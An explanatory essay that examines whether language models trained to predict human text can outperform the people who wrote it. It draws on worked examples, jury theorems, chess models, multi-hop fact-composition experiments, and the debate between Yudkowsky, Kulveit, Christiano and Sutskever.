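Imagine a chemist and a lawyer. Each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, so on a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. Each also writes 90% of the text in their own field. A perfect learner therefore answers a chemistry question like the chemist 90% of the time and like the lawyer 10% of the time, and its accuracy is

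$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 84\%$$

The same holds for law, so the model scores 84% overall and beats both of them by 24 points. This advantage depends entirely on how much of the text in each field its expert writes. If each wrote half of the text in both fields, the model would score 60%. If each wrote only 30% of the text in their own field and 70% in the other's, the model would score 48%, worse than either of them.

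Sampling at a low temperature can add denoising to selection, because the model then favors its most probable answer. If the chemist's errors are random slips, the right answer is the most probable one on every chemistry question, and the model's score rises to 100%. But if the chemist is consistently wrong about a tenth of chemistry, the model repeats those mistakes and scores 90%.

Abreu and colleagues state the condition for two contributors, *a* and *b*, as a theorem. A perfect learner at a temperature of 1 can beat both of them only if

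$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\,\big] > 0$$

The first bracket is contributor *a*'s advantage in expected reward on question *x*. The second is how much *a*'s weight in the mixture exceeds *b*'s. So on average over the test questions, the contributor who is better on a question must also be more likely to have written text about it. For the chemist and the lawyer, the product of the two brackets is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 in both fields.

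The theorem follows from adding two inequalities. The model differs from *b* only in the share of answers it takes from *a*, so it beats *b* only if the average of *g*(*a* | *x*)(*r<sub>x</sub>*(*f<sub>a</sub>*) − *r<sub>x</sub>*(*f<sub>b</sub>*)) is positive. By the same reasoning, it beats *a* only if the average of *g*(*b* | *x*)(*r<sub>x</sub>*(*f<sub>b</sub>*) − *r<sub>x</sub>*(*f<sub>a</sub>*)) is positive.

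The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the chemistry figures stay the same, but in law the chemist is right 50% of the time and the lawyer 40%, and the two write about law equally often. The average product is then 0.24, which satisfies the condition, but the model scores 64.5% and the chemist 70%. No weighting could raise the model's score above the chemist's, because the chemist is more accurate than the lawyer in both fields.

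Abreu and colleagues tested selection in the same fictional world. They divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each contributor areas of expertise that amounted to 1% of all the facts in some runs and 10% in others. A setting called α controlled how far contributors kept to what they knew. If *s* is a contributor's accuracy on a cluster, the contributor wrote down each fact in it with probability

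$$\alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$$

The researchers varied α, which controlled how much contributors avoided writing about clusters on which they were always wrong. Contributors still wrote down a fifth of the facts in those clusters at α = 0.8, and none at α = 1. Accuracy rose as α increased between these values. With enough contributors, the model came close to perfect accuracy even though each contributor knew only 1% of the world.

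These conditions were favourable. Suppose that one contributor in a hundred knows a given cluster perfectly and the others know nothing about it. At α = 0.8, only about 5% of what contributors write about that cluster is correct, because so few of them know it. The correct answer can still be the most common, but only because the wrong answers are spread over many alternatives. Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but as they describe the method, the false beliefs were again random. The experiment therefore tests selection and denoising together, and does not test whether selection can overcome an error that many contributors share.

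Real training text offers clues about expertise that a model can use, such as vocabulary, style and the name of a website. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that when developers attached web addresses to training documents, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score on nine tasks that an ordinary model reached after 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic did not speed up training noticeably. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) cites earlier researchers who argued that such information helps models recognize high-quality sources. Faster learning is consistent with that argument, but it could have other causes, and neither result compares a model with its contributors.

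Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting claims from invented sources. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, which is what selection requires. But when the researchers repeated the claim from the less credible source, the preference reversed. The conflicting claims were in the prompt, not in the training text, so the study does not measure how models weigh sources as they learn.

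### Errors that people share

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters err independently, but people seldom do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who don't influence one another can still make the same errors if they share evidence, concepts or methods. If a textbook contains a mistake, thousands of readers who have never met will give the same wrong answer.

A more realistic version of Condorcet's theorem allows for shared evidence that is sometimes misleading. Suppose the evidence is good on 80% of yes-or-no questions, where each person is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the other 20%, where each person is right 30% of the time. The majority of a large crowd is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so the crowd's accuracy approaches 80%, and adding more contributors of the same kind cannot raise that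 limit. Under Condorcet's original assumptions, a large enough crowd would almost always be right, because the average person is right 62% of the time.

Chess players share errors too. Anderson and colleagues report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. Random mistakes would be much harder to predict. They also describe a tempting but wrong pawn move that Maia predicts players will make until they reach a rating of about 1500. A model trained on weaker players' games would choose that move no matter how low its temperature was.

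In 2025, more than 143,000 people on Chess.com chose their moves by vote in a game against Magnus Carlsen, then the top-ranked player in the world, and drew. The result fits the jury theorem, but TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd also had five coaches and a forum with more than 30,000 comments. On the fifth move, 35% voted for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and it fell only 700 votes short of being chosen.

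Polls of language models show more precisely how shared errors limit the gains from pooling. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the results of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The best model was right 90.5% of the time, but the most common answer among all 15 was right only 84.3% of the time. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes to mean that the group had the answers but no vote could extract them. That reading is too generous, and the vote's low score is better evidence, because if each question had four options, 15 independent random guessers would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

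### An insight that one contributor has

Suppose one contributor in a hundred has worked out the right answer to a question, and the other 99 all give the accepted answer, which is wrong. At a temperature of 1, the model gives the right answer 1% of the time. At 0.5 it does so about once in 10,000 attempts, and near 0 it almost never does. Lowering the temperature removes the insight along with the blunders because both are rare.

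If the other 99 instead guess at random among 1,000 possible answers, the right answer gets about 1.1% of the mixture and each wrong one about 0.1%. Sampling at a low temperature then gives the right answer every time. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which every question has one contributor who knows the answer and the rest choose at random.

People who lack an insight rarely guess at random, though. Before Copernicus, most astronomers gave the same answer about how the planets were arranged. Selection could preserve the insight if its author wrote most of the text in some recognizable context, but when the question is asked in ordinary words, the accepted answer has most of the weight. New ideas are also often highly specific, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters tend to miss truths of that kind. Evidence may convince nearly everyone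 that the world will warm, but not that it will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees.

The same problem appears when developers sample many whole answers from a model and keep the most common one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) describes a test with three models, 150 questions and 16 samples for each question. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time, while the right answer was somewhere among the 16 samples 87.7% of the time. When the most common answer was wrong, the right one was still among the samples in 43% of cases. Recovering it requires some way to recognize a good answer other than by its popularity. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) proposes training a model with reinforcement learning to compare the candidates and write a final answer, which goes beyond prediction alone.

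### Organized knowledge

Zhang and colleagues attribute ChessFormer's results to the removal of errors, not to new abstract reasoning. They write that denoising gives no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions that a human expert could not devise.

The political scientist Henry Farrell welcomes that conclusion in Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*. He follows Gopnik in regarding language models as a cultural technology, a new way of organizing human intelligence. On this view, ChessFormer extracts what a crowd of mediocre players collectively knows and makes it more useful than any one player's knowledge. Farrell also thinks Zhang and colleagues found evidence against artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people across the board. This goes further than what they wrote, because a lack of evidence from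 denoising leaves open whether a model could find new solutions in some other way.

Farrell's description suits a single move but understates what pooling can do over many moves. A weak player who avoids a serious mistake on 95% of moves, independently each time, gets through 40 moves without one in about 13% of games. At the same error rate, that person would complete a 200-step calculation or computer program without a mistake in about one attempt out of 28,000. If the most popular step is right at every point, a model that always takes it finishes correctly every time. It could therefore complete a long piece of work that none of its contributors ever completed, although most of them could have supplied any given step. Pooling fails at a step where most people would go wrong.

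## The view that combining contributors yields answers none of them had

Denoising and selection both use answers that contributors already give. But people's records can also jointly imply an answer that none of them has. If one person knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer won, their notes together show which award the film's writer won, which neither of them knows.

A model generalizes across contributors when it combines what several people knew to answer a question that none of them could. The theorem about perfect imitation does not rule this out, because it covers only contexts in which people have written.

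### Inference from two people's records

Cunningham shows how such an inference can work with a small linear model. A question is a list of attributes, each with the value 1 or −1, and each attribute has a hidden weight. With three attributes, the right answer is

$$a = q_1 w_1 + q_2 w_2 + q_3 w_3$$

Suppose the weights are 5, 2 and 1. Ann and Ben have each seen the answers to two questions, and they know the signs and the totals but not the weights. Ann has seen 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 and 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. Ben has seen 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 and 5 + 2 − 1 = 6. Nobody has seen the answer to 5 − 2 − 1.

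Ann's totals differ by 4, which is twice the second weight, so she knows this weight is 2. The other two weights add up to 6, but she can't tell how the 6 is divided between them. Cunningham assumes that people expect every weight to come from the same bell curve around zero. Ann's best guess is therefore 3 for each, and she answers 3 − 2 − 3 = −2. Ben can work out that the third weight is 1 and that the other two add up to 7. He guesses 3.5 for each and answers −1.

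A learner with both records knows that the second weight is 2 and the third is 1, so the first must be 5 and the answer is 2. It can also get the answer without the weights, since 4 + 6 − 8 = 2. Pooling Ann's and Ben's answers could not produce 2, because the mixture contains only −2 and −1.

The inference relies on the assumption that the attributes' effects simply add up. If the second and third attributes also affected each other, the same three totals would fit many answers. A neural network also has to fill gaps using some assumption, which depends on its design and training. So the linear model shows that combining records can produce a new answer, but not that language models do this.

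Cunningham also describes how the advantage can disappear. Suppose Ann and Ben write down an answer to every possible question, including those they can only guess at. Cunningham conjectures that the learner then learns the average of their estimated weights, which would be 3.25, 2.75 and 2. An ordinary least-squares fit gives exactly this result here, because Ann and Ben answer the same questions.

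| Question | Right answer | Ann | Ben | Learner with observations only | Learner with guesses too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 2 + 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 − 2 + 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 + 2 − 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 − 2 − 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −1.5 |

Ann's average squared error on these questions is 8, and Ben's is 4.5. The learner's error is 0 if Ann and Ben record only what they saw. If they also record their guesses, it is about 4.6, slightly worse than Ben's.

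A language model that had learned the mixture would answer the last question with −2 half the time and −1 the other half. Once Ann and Ben have written down their guesses, the question is one that people have written about, so the ceiling on imitation applies again. Cunningham concludes that language models work so well only because people tend to write about what they know.

### Knowledge in separate languages

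Clear examples of such inference in real language models were hard to find when Cunningham wrote. Cunningham suggests translation between two languages when no one speaks both, but knew of no test of this. Cunningham also points to OpenAI's GPT-3, which answered questions in Catalan fairly well although Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text, and infers that GPT-3 can give answers in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knows. This inference is shaky because Catalan has millions of speakers, most of whom also read Spanish.

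Models often fail to carry knowledge from one language to another. Goldman and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models, answering without written reasoning, often could not recall a fact in one language if only another language's Wikipedia contained it (cited in Howe and Wingate, 2026, *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*).

To study the problem in isolation, Howe and Wingate made up to eight copies of a model's vocabulary and wrote an equal share of the training text in each. The word "apple" in one copy then had nothing visibly in common with "apple" in another, although both copies had the same grammar and described the same world. An ideal learner would notice what the copies shared and learn everything once. A model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach a particular loss with eight copies as with one.

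Translations between the copies helped surprisingly little. The models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly, but in most conditions this did not lead them to apply what they learned from one copy to the other. When the researchers started a model with identical representations for matching words, it learned as fast as a model with one vocabulary. So the network could represent the shared solution, but training did not produce it. The largest models had about a billion parameters, and real languages share names, numbers and borrowed words, which should make sharing easier. Still, the result shows that a network can learn from two contributors without combining their knowledge.

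### Better assumptions and tacit knowledge

Cunningham names two other ways an imitator could beat every contributor on a single question. One is to start from better assumptions. Two learners with identical records can make different predictions. For example, one may fit a straight line to a few points while the other fits a wave to the same points. If the true pattern is a wave, the learner that expects waves does better. A model that learned to predict astronomical records might find cycles in them that no astronomer had noticed.

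Research that began in the 1950s gives this idea some support. Simple statistical formulas made better clinical judgments than experts when only a few pieces of information mattered. But researchers fitted those formulas to data, and Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people because of better assumptions.

The other way is to use tacit knowledge, which people can apply but can't state. Many people can recognize a persuasive text but can't write one. Take the weights 5, 2 and 1 again, and let the total be the quality of a design. Suppose a person rates every finished design correctly but wrongly believes that the second attribute lowers its quality. That person will build the design 5 − 2 + 1, which scores 4. A model that has learned to predict the person's ratings can check all eight possible designs and find the one that scores 8.

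Here prediction supplies the ratings, but the better design comes from searching the options. Cunningham's real example also goes beyond prediction, because Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to write summaries that people would rate highly. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though Cunningham points out that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted.

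### Two facts from two contributors

Abreu and colleagues tested generalization across contributors directly, in the fictional world they had used to study denoising and selection. This time each contributor knew one cluster of facts and wrote nothing false. A test question might be which award the screenwriter of a certain film had received. No contributor could answer it, because the screenwriter was in one contributor's cluster and the award was in another's.

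The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs of single facts. To show the model what two-step questions look like, they added 80,000 two-step sentences, each using two facts from the same contributor. The model recalled single facts almost perfectly and answered 34% of the test questions correctly. Always naming the most common answer of the right type, which requires no combining, scores 20%.

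Varying the phrasing of the single facts raised the score to 37%, while varying the phrasing of the two-step sentences made no difference. The score also rose steadily with the number of two-step sentences in the training text. But contributors can supply only a limited number of these sentences, because each knows only a small part of the world.

Abreu and colleagues' theory implies that the score should have been higher. A learner can store every two-step answer separately, or store the single facts and a rule for combining them. If it learns the simplest solution, it will use the rule once storing all the two-step answers would take more space than storing the single facts and the rule. This world had about 54,500 single facts, so 80,000 examples should have been enough unless the rule took up as much space as some 25,500 stored answers. The low score suggests that training does not reliably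 find the simplest solution.

Accuracy improved much more, to above 60%, when the model wrote out the intermediate step, naming the screenwriter first and then the award. According to Abreu and colleagues, writing the step turns generalization into selection. One contributor can answer "Who was the screenwriter?", and once the name is written, another can answer "Which award did this person receive?"

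This is right about the separate steps, but the whole answer goes beyond imitating any single author. A perfect imitator that had just named the screenwriter would be writing as the contributor who knows the film, and that contributor does not know about the award. To finish correctly, the model has to continue as a different contributor, one who knows about the award. No training text showed it how to switch contributors mid-answer.

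Abreu and colleagues write that their framework does not capture what they call skill discovery. In their experiment, every fact and every relation between facts was already in some contributor's text, and the two-step sentences showed how to combine them.

### Why one step is harder than two

Other experiments show that models have difficulty combining facts when they must answer at once. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned each fact. Asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse, all four did no better than chance when they had to answer at once, but did well when they could write out the intermediate step.

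The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could sometimes combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step if they had appeared in the same training document or if both were in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues observe that when facts appear in the same document, people have already recognized that they are related. This case is less interesting for the question of new ideas, since an insight often connects things that nobody had considered together.

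The failure is only partial. Llama 3 also learned invented facts linking fictional people to real things, such as a person's favorite programming language. It then answered about 20% of questions that combined such a fact with something it already knew, such as who created the language, even though no document could have contained those answers.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty arises because Hay is an output when the model learns about the marriage but an input when it learns about the birthplace. A model that writes the name down then receives it as an input, but one that answers at once has to convert the output into an input inside the network.

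Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found evidence for a mismatch of this kind. They trained an eight-layer network from scratch on artificial facts. It learned to combine two facts only if the second had already served as the second step in other training examples. The lower layers computed the intermediate answer correctly, but the upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output, so they could not use the intermediate answer to look up another fact. Sending the result through the same layers a second time helped substantially.

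Next-token prediction may add its own difficulty. Most experiments of this type compute the loss only on the final answer, whereas a language model has to predict every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared the two losses on questions whose intermediate answers had never been used as intermediate answers in training. A standard network answered at most 1.2% of these questions correctly under either loss.

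They therefore designed a network that runs twice and passes the intermediate answer to the second run as if it were a word. When the loss covered only the final answer, the best version ended at 96% to 100% accuracy. When the loss covered every token, the same version peaked at 78% on average, then got worse and ended between 14% and 86%. It still recalled both facts while its accuracy fell. These networks had only a few million parameters, so the result may not carry over to large models, but it shows that learning to predict text better can make a network worse at combining what it knows.

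Another remedy is to change the training text. *WRAP++* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads pairs of connected documents and writes questions that can't be answered from either document alone, along with step-by-step answers. Other models then train on these questions and answers. The first model does the combining before that training, with both documents in its prompt.

### Scale and written reasoning

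Larger models still have this problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text. The models had to give a person's birth year from a prompt that contained three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better, even though all the facts were in the prompt.

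Larger models can answer questions like this. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt gave the facts, using invented names, the models answered every two-step question correctly. When they had to recall real facts from training, they got only 37% to 64% of two-step questions right, although the researchers had checked that the models knew each fact. They got at most 12% of four-step questions right from memory.

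Even the scores for two steps from memory may be inflated. Detkov and colleagues removed chains whose ends were directly linked in the database Wikidata, but some webpage may still have stated the combined fact.

They also gave 15 models a list of links in a random network and asked for a point exactly two links from a starting point. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron succeeded 9% to 40% of the time, although they could name a direct neighbor at least 99% of the time. The other models, which ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, followed the same pattern. Greater size therefore seems to help more when a question spells out a short chain and the facts are in the prompt than when the model has to recall the facts or find the chain itself.

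Written reasoning helps more. It let Balesni's models combine facts that they otherwise could not combine at all, and it nearly doubled the score in Abreu's experiment. It doesn't require a reward or a search, because a model can write out a step by predicting text. Both groups gave their models examples of written steps during training. Still, the results are evidence that prediction can produce answers no contributor had, as long as the model may take more than one step to reach them.

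### Facts scattered across many documents

In the two-step experiments, each fact was stated somewhere in the training text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether models can learn a fact that no document states. They trained GPT-3.5 further on thousands of statements about the distances and directions between known cities and five unnamed places. One was Paris, which appeared only under a label such as "City 50337". They left out cities within 2,000 kilometers of each unnamed place and added small errors to the distances.

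The statements identified the place only when combined, much as distances to several known points fix a position on a map. During the test, the models could not see the statements or write out their reasoning. On average, they named the right city 56% of the time. They could also answer questions about the country and its food, which the new training text never mentioned.

GPT-3.5 could also learn from pairs of inputs and outputs, and could often write down the function that connected them, including unusual ones such as *x* + 883. In another task, the models learned from single coin flips whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no small group of examples contained the answer. From the probabilities a model assigned, the researchers could tell which coin it had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in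 all eight for GPT-4.

The results were uneven. GPT-3.5 struggled with more complicated functions, and did poorly in absolute terms when the examples came from two unnamed functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Treutlein and colleagues also note that they built special training sets, whereas the clues in ordinary text are mixed with a lot of irrelevant material.

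These successes are surprising given the failures with two facts, since both involve separate documents. The training objective probably explains the difference. A model that treats City 50337 as Paris will predict thousands of distances better, so training reinforces the inference. Connecting Russ's marriage with Hay's birthplace doesn't help the model predict either sentence. It would help only with a text about the birthplace of Russ's spouse, and the training data contains none. On this account, training encourages a model to infer hidden causes that explain many observations, but does little to encourage it to connect two facts whose combination nobody has written about.

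Models can also learn false connections. In *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), five models with seven to nine billion parameters learned where fictional people lived and, for a fifth of them, which language they spoke. The models correctly inferred which language the others spoke. But when the researchers paired countries with programming languages instead, the models made the same sort of inference. For example, the models might conclude that a person codes in Java because of where that person lives.

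Researchers ranked ten possible answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. For real pairs of cities and languages, the expected answer had an average rank between 0 and 0.13. For countries and programming languages, it was between 0.15 and 3.63. The models could learn the connection from a handful of people for each pair.

Huang and colleagues call the false inferences hallucinations, and argue that they come from the same mechanism as the correct ones. That label is a little harsh, because every example the models were given did fit the pattern. The models put too little weight on the background knowledge that a country doesn't determine anyone's programming language. People who draw new conclusions from scattered records face the same risk, and need a way to check which conclusions are true.

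### Whether recombination is insight

One can object that none of this is insight. Ann's and Ben's records already implied the answer 2, and the list of distances already implied Paris. A learner that works out what a record implies adds only what was, in some sense, already there. Yiu and colleagues would presumably count such answers as interpolation.

This objection excludes too much, because much human discovery consists of working out what the record implies but no one yet knows. A theorem follows from its axioms, yet people can take centuries to prove it, and nobody credits Euclid with discovering everything that follows from his axioms.

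A well-known example is Don Swanson's 1986 paper *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. Some papers reported that these patients' blood was often unusually thick and that its platelets, the cells that form clots, tended to stick together. Papers on diet reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson, an information scientist and not a physician, read both sets of papers and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

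In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported a controlled trial in which fish oil helped patients who had Raynaud's alone tolerate cold for longer, but did not clearly help those who had it as part of another disease. Swanson had used only published findings to propose the treatment, and the idea seems to have been new to everyone. His proposal resembles the two-step questions because it combines two facts, that fish oil affects the blood in a certain way and that the blood matters in Raynaud's. If it was an insight, then an idea can be an insight even when every part of it has already been published.

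Swanson's task, however, was harder than the two-step experiments in two respects. First, he had to work out which facts to combine. A question about the award that a film's screenwriter received specifies which facts to look up and in what order, but "What might help people with Raynaud's?" does not mention blood or fish oil. Second, there were many possible combinations. A million papers form about 500 billion pairs, and nearly all of them yield nothing useful.

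The other difference is that Swanson's conclusion did not follow logically from the papers. Thick blood might have been a side effect of the disease, in which case thinning it would not have helped. The papers made the idea worth testing, but a trial was needed to show that it was right for some patients and not clearly right for others. In the invented worlds, combining two true facts always gave a true answer.

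Finding the pairs does not necessarily take intelligence. Swanson and the psychiatrist Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, that listed the terms two sets of papers had in common. A person still had to decide which shared terms pointed to a real connection. A language model is trained on far more text than any such person has read and contains a good deal of information about how blood, diet and disease are related, so it may be able to make that judgment well. But the experiments on two-step questions do not test this, because the questions give the model no choice of routes.

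A more limited objection still holds, which is that recombination works with the concepts contributors already have. The learner in Cunningham's example can work out the three weights, but if a fourth attribute also matters and nobody recorded it, no rearrangement of Ann's and Ben's totals will reveal it. Harvey could compare the heart to a pump using concepts already found in the writings of his time. The equivalence principle may have required a new concept, and experiments on combining contributors' facts have not yet tested whether a model can supply one.

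## The view that predicting people can take more than human ability

A text can depend on things its writer did not know. For example, the temperatures in a farmer's diary depend on the weather, so a model that predicted them well would have learned something about the weather that the farmer may never have noticed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes from cases like this that predicting what people write can take more ability than people have.

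### Multiplying and factoring

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. One line might read 8633, 89, 97. The writer picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but the product comes first in the line, so the model has to factor 8633 to predict the rest.

Suppose each number is one token and the smaller prime always comes first. A model that treats all 21 two-digit primes as equally likely has a loss of about 3.0 on the token 89, while a model that can factor has a loss of 0. A computer can multiply primes hundreds of digits long in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to recover the primes either. The example shows only that predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

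This view is consistent with the theorem that a perfect imitator cannot beat its best contributor. The theorem compares the model with what people wrote after a given context, and the writer of the list did write 89 after 8633. But the writer could do so only because they had chosen the primes first. Given only 8633, the same person might fail to factor it. So a perfect imitator can surpass the person who wrote the text if that person knew something in advance that the preceding text does not reveal.

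Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper comes from an experiment, and a news report comes from events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. A writer may spend hours on a page that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Even mistakes are harder to predict than to make. People make them without trying, but an actress would have to understand a particular person well to guess which mistakes that person will make, and she need not be prone to the same ones herself.

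Tom Shlomi, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, points out that many texts give an outcome before the events that led to it. For example, if the record of a chess game names the winner above the moves, a good enough predictor that reads "White wins" should produce winning moves for White. Another commenter objects that these would still be the moves of human winners, which are much weaker than those of the chess program Stockfish.

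### Brahe's notebooks

The person who wrote down the primes knew them, but Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also describe a record containing a law that its author didn't know. Their example appears in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night, and Johannes Kepler later found in those records that planets move in ellipses.

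Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a model that knows only texts written up to 1601 and has to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. The better it predicts where Mars will be, the lower its loss. Training would therefore strengthen whatever in the network helps predict the dates when Mars appears to reverse direction across the sky. The loss doesn't depend on whether Brahe understood why Mars does this.

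When the text records a measurement, comparing the model's output with it indirectly tests ideas against the world. This partly answers Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, who hold that prediction never does so. The model still cannot choose what to measure next.

A model could predict Mars well, however, without having found Kepler's law. Earlier astronomers predicted the planets fairly well with circles that moved on other circles, and a network could do the same with a great many circles. In a note to their answer, Yudkowsky and Soares mention studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. They also concede that the models of early 2025 were "not quite there yet", although, according to a later note, AI systems have since done new mathematical work. The Mars example makes it plausible that a model could out-predict its contributors, but it is weaker support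 for the idea that prediction produces new concepts.

Old records also determine only part of what later ones will contain, so a model could predict some later discoveries from them but not others. In the discussion of a post titled *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, Yudkowsky suggests training a model on scientific papers up to 2010, each headed by its date and title, and then asking it for papers from 2020. One reader replies that no earlier paper determines the properties of a bacterium that nobody has yet found. Another answers that Charles Darwin correctly inferred from the shape of an orchid that a moth with a very long proboscis must exist.

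### Whether training reaches that far

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, that training a model on a task with no human ceiling does not guarantee that the model will exceed human ability. Kulveit agrees that the difficulty of predicting text has no limit, but points out that the same is true of tasks people already face. Human brains try to predict sensory input, which for a physicist at a particle accelerator includes the output of the detectors. Doing this perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe. People would also profit from predicting lottery numbers, but that is very little evidence of what they can do.

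Kulveit argues that what a system learns depends on its resources. A network has limited capacity, and training tends to use it where it lowers the loss most. The most efficient way to predict a person's systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that causes them, in which case the predictor is imitating the person after all. Random errors may not be worth predicting.

The incentive to learn factoring can be very weak. If roughly one token in a million is a two-digit prime from such a list, learning to factor reduces the loss by 3.0 on each of those tokens but lowers the average loss by only 0.000003. Almost anything else the network could learn would help more. Knowledge of how cells, markets or people behave improves predictions across millions of documents, so training is more likely to push that knowledge beyond the human level.

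The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar point with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. But a player can win a third of the time by choosing at random, without learning anything about encryption, so the difficulty of perfect play doesn't show how capable an actual player is.

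In the thread *GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors*, Yudkowsky replies that the post answers only the argument that a model trained to imitate human text has no reason to learn abilities humans lack. The critics agree with him that this argument is wrong. Kulveit accepts this outright, and Christiano expects predictors to become much smarter than people in the limit. They disagree about how much this shows about the models people actually build.

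Christiano also proposes a way to find out where a model's ability comes from. One can ask the model to predict directly how a news story will end, or to predict what a person would write when reasoning about the story step by step. If the written reasoning leads to better forecasts, much of the model's ability comes from copying steps of human thought. If the direct forecast is better, the model has learned something about the news that people don't put into words. Christiano expected each method to be better in some respects, and copying human steps to be more useful for most work.

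### Asking for a person who does not exist

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the averaging view to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. Sutskever replied that you could ask a smart enough network what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Perhaps no such person exists, but the network may be able to extrapolate. In his view, to predict ordinary people well, the network has to learn how their thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to what they write. It could then work out what someone with a different combination of traits would write, including someone with far greater mental ability than anyone alive. Sutskever thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

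However, people have already written about imaginary geniuses. Suppose a model is given a prompt in which the greatest scientist of all time is about to explain what dark matter is. Similar passages occur in novels, jokes and advertisements, and none of their authors knew the answer. A model that predicts text well would continue as those authors do, with something that sounds profound, because that is an accurate prediction of how people portray genius.

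Sutskever's proposal would work better with a prompt that refers to ability itself rather than to people's idea of it. Chess ratings, for example, measure ability. A model trained on games labelled with the players' ratings could learn how moves change as ratings rise, and a researcher could then ask it for a game at a higher rating than any in the data. Zhang and colleagues did not give ChessFormer ratings, so their results do not show whether this would work. However, their explanation of why ChessFormer 1500 did not improve suggests a limit. A model could extrapolate to higher ratings by removing random mistakes, but it may learn little from weaker players' games about what the strongest players understand.

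In November 2025 Sutskever sounded less confident. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he said in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*. He likened models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, rather than one who practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model trains on and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models still make. He also doubted that training at a hundred times the scale would transform what models can do.

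This revises the premise of the 2023 argument more than its logic. The argument applied only to a smart enough network, and working out how a nonexistent person would think requires generalizing well. If models generalize much worse than people, they will probably do this less well. But Sutskever did not say that prediction can never surpass people. A model that learns less than a person from each text can still learn more in total, because it trains on so many more texts. In 2023 he already thought that general AI would probably need something beyond the methods of the time.

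### Knowing and saying

A model may also have learned more than its answers show. Cunningham suggested that a model might find cycles in astronomical records by starting from better assumptions than astronomers did, but he notes that such a discovery could stay hidden. He compares the question "Where will Venus be on June the 16th?" with the unfinished record "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

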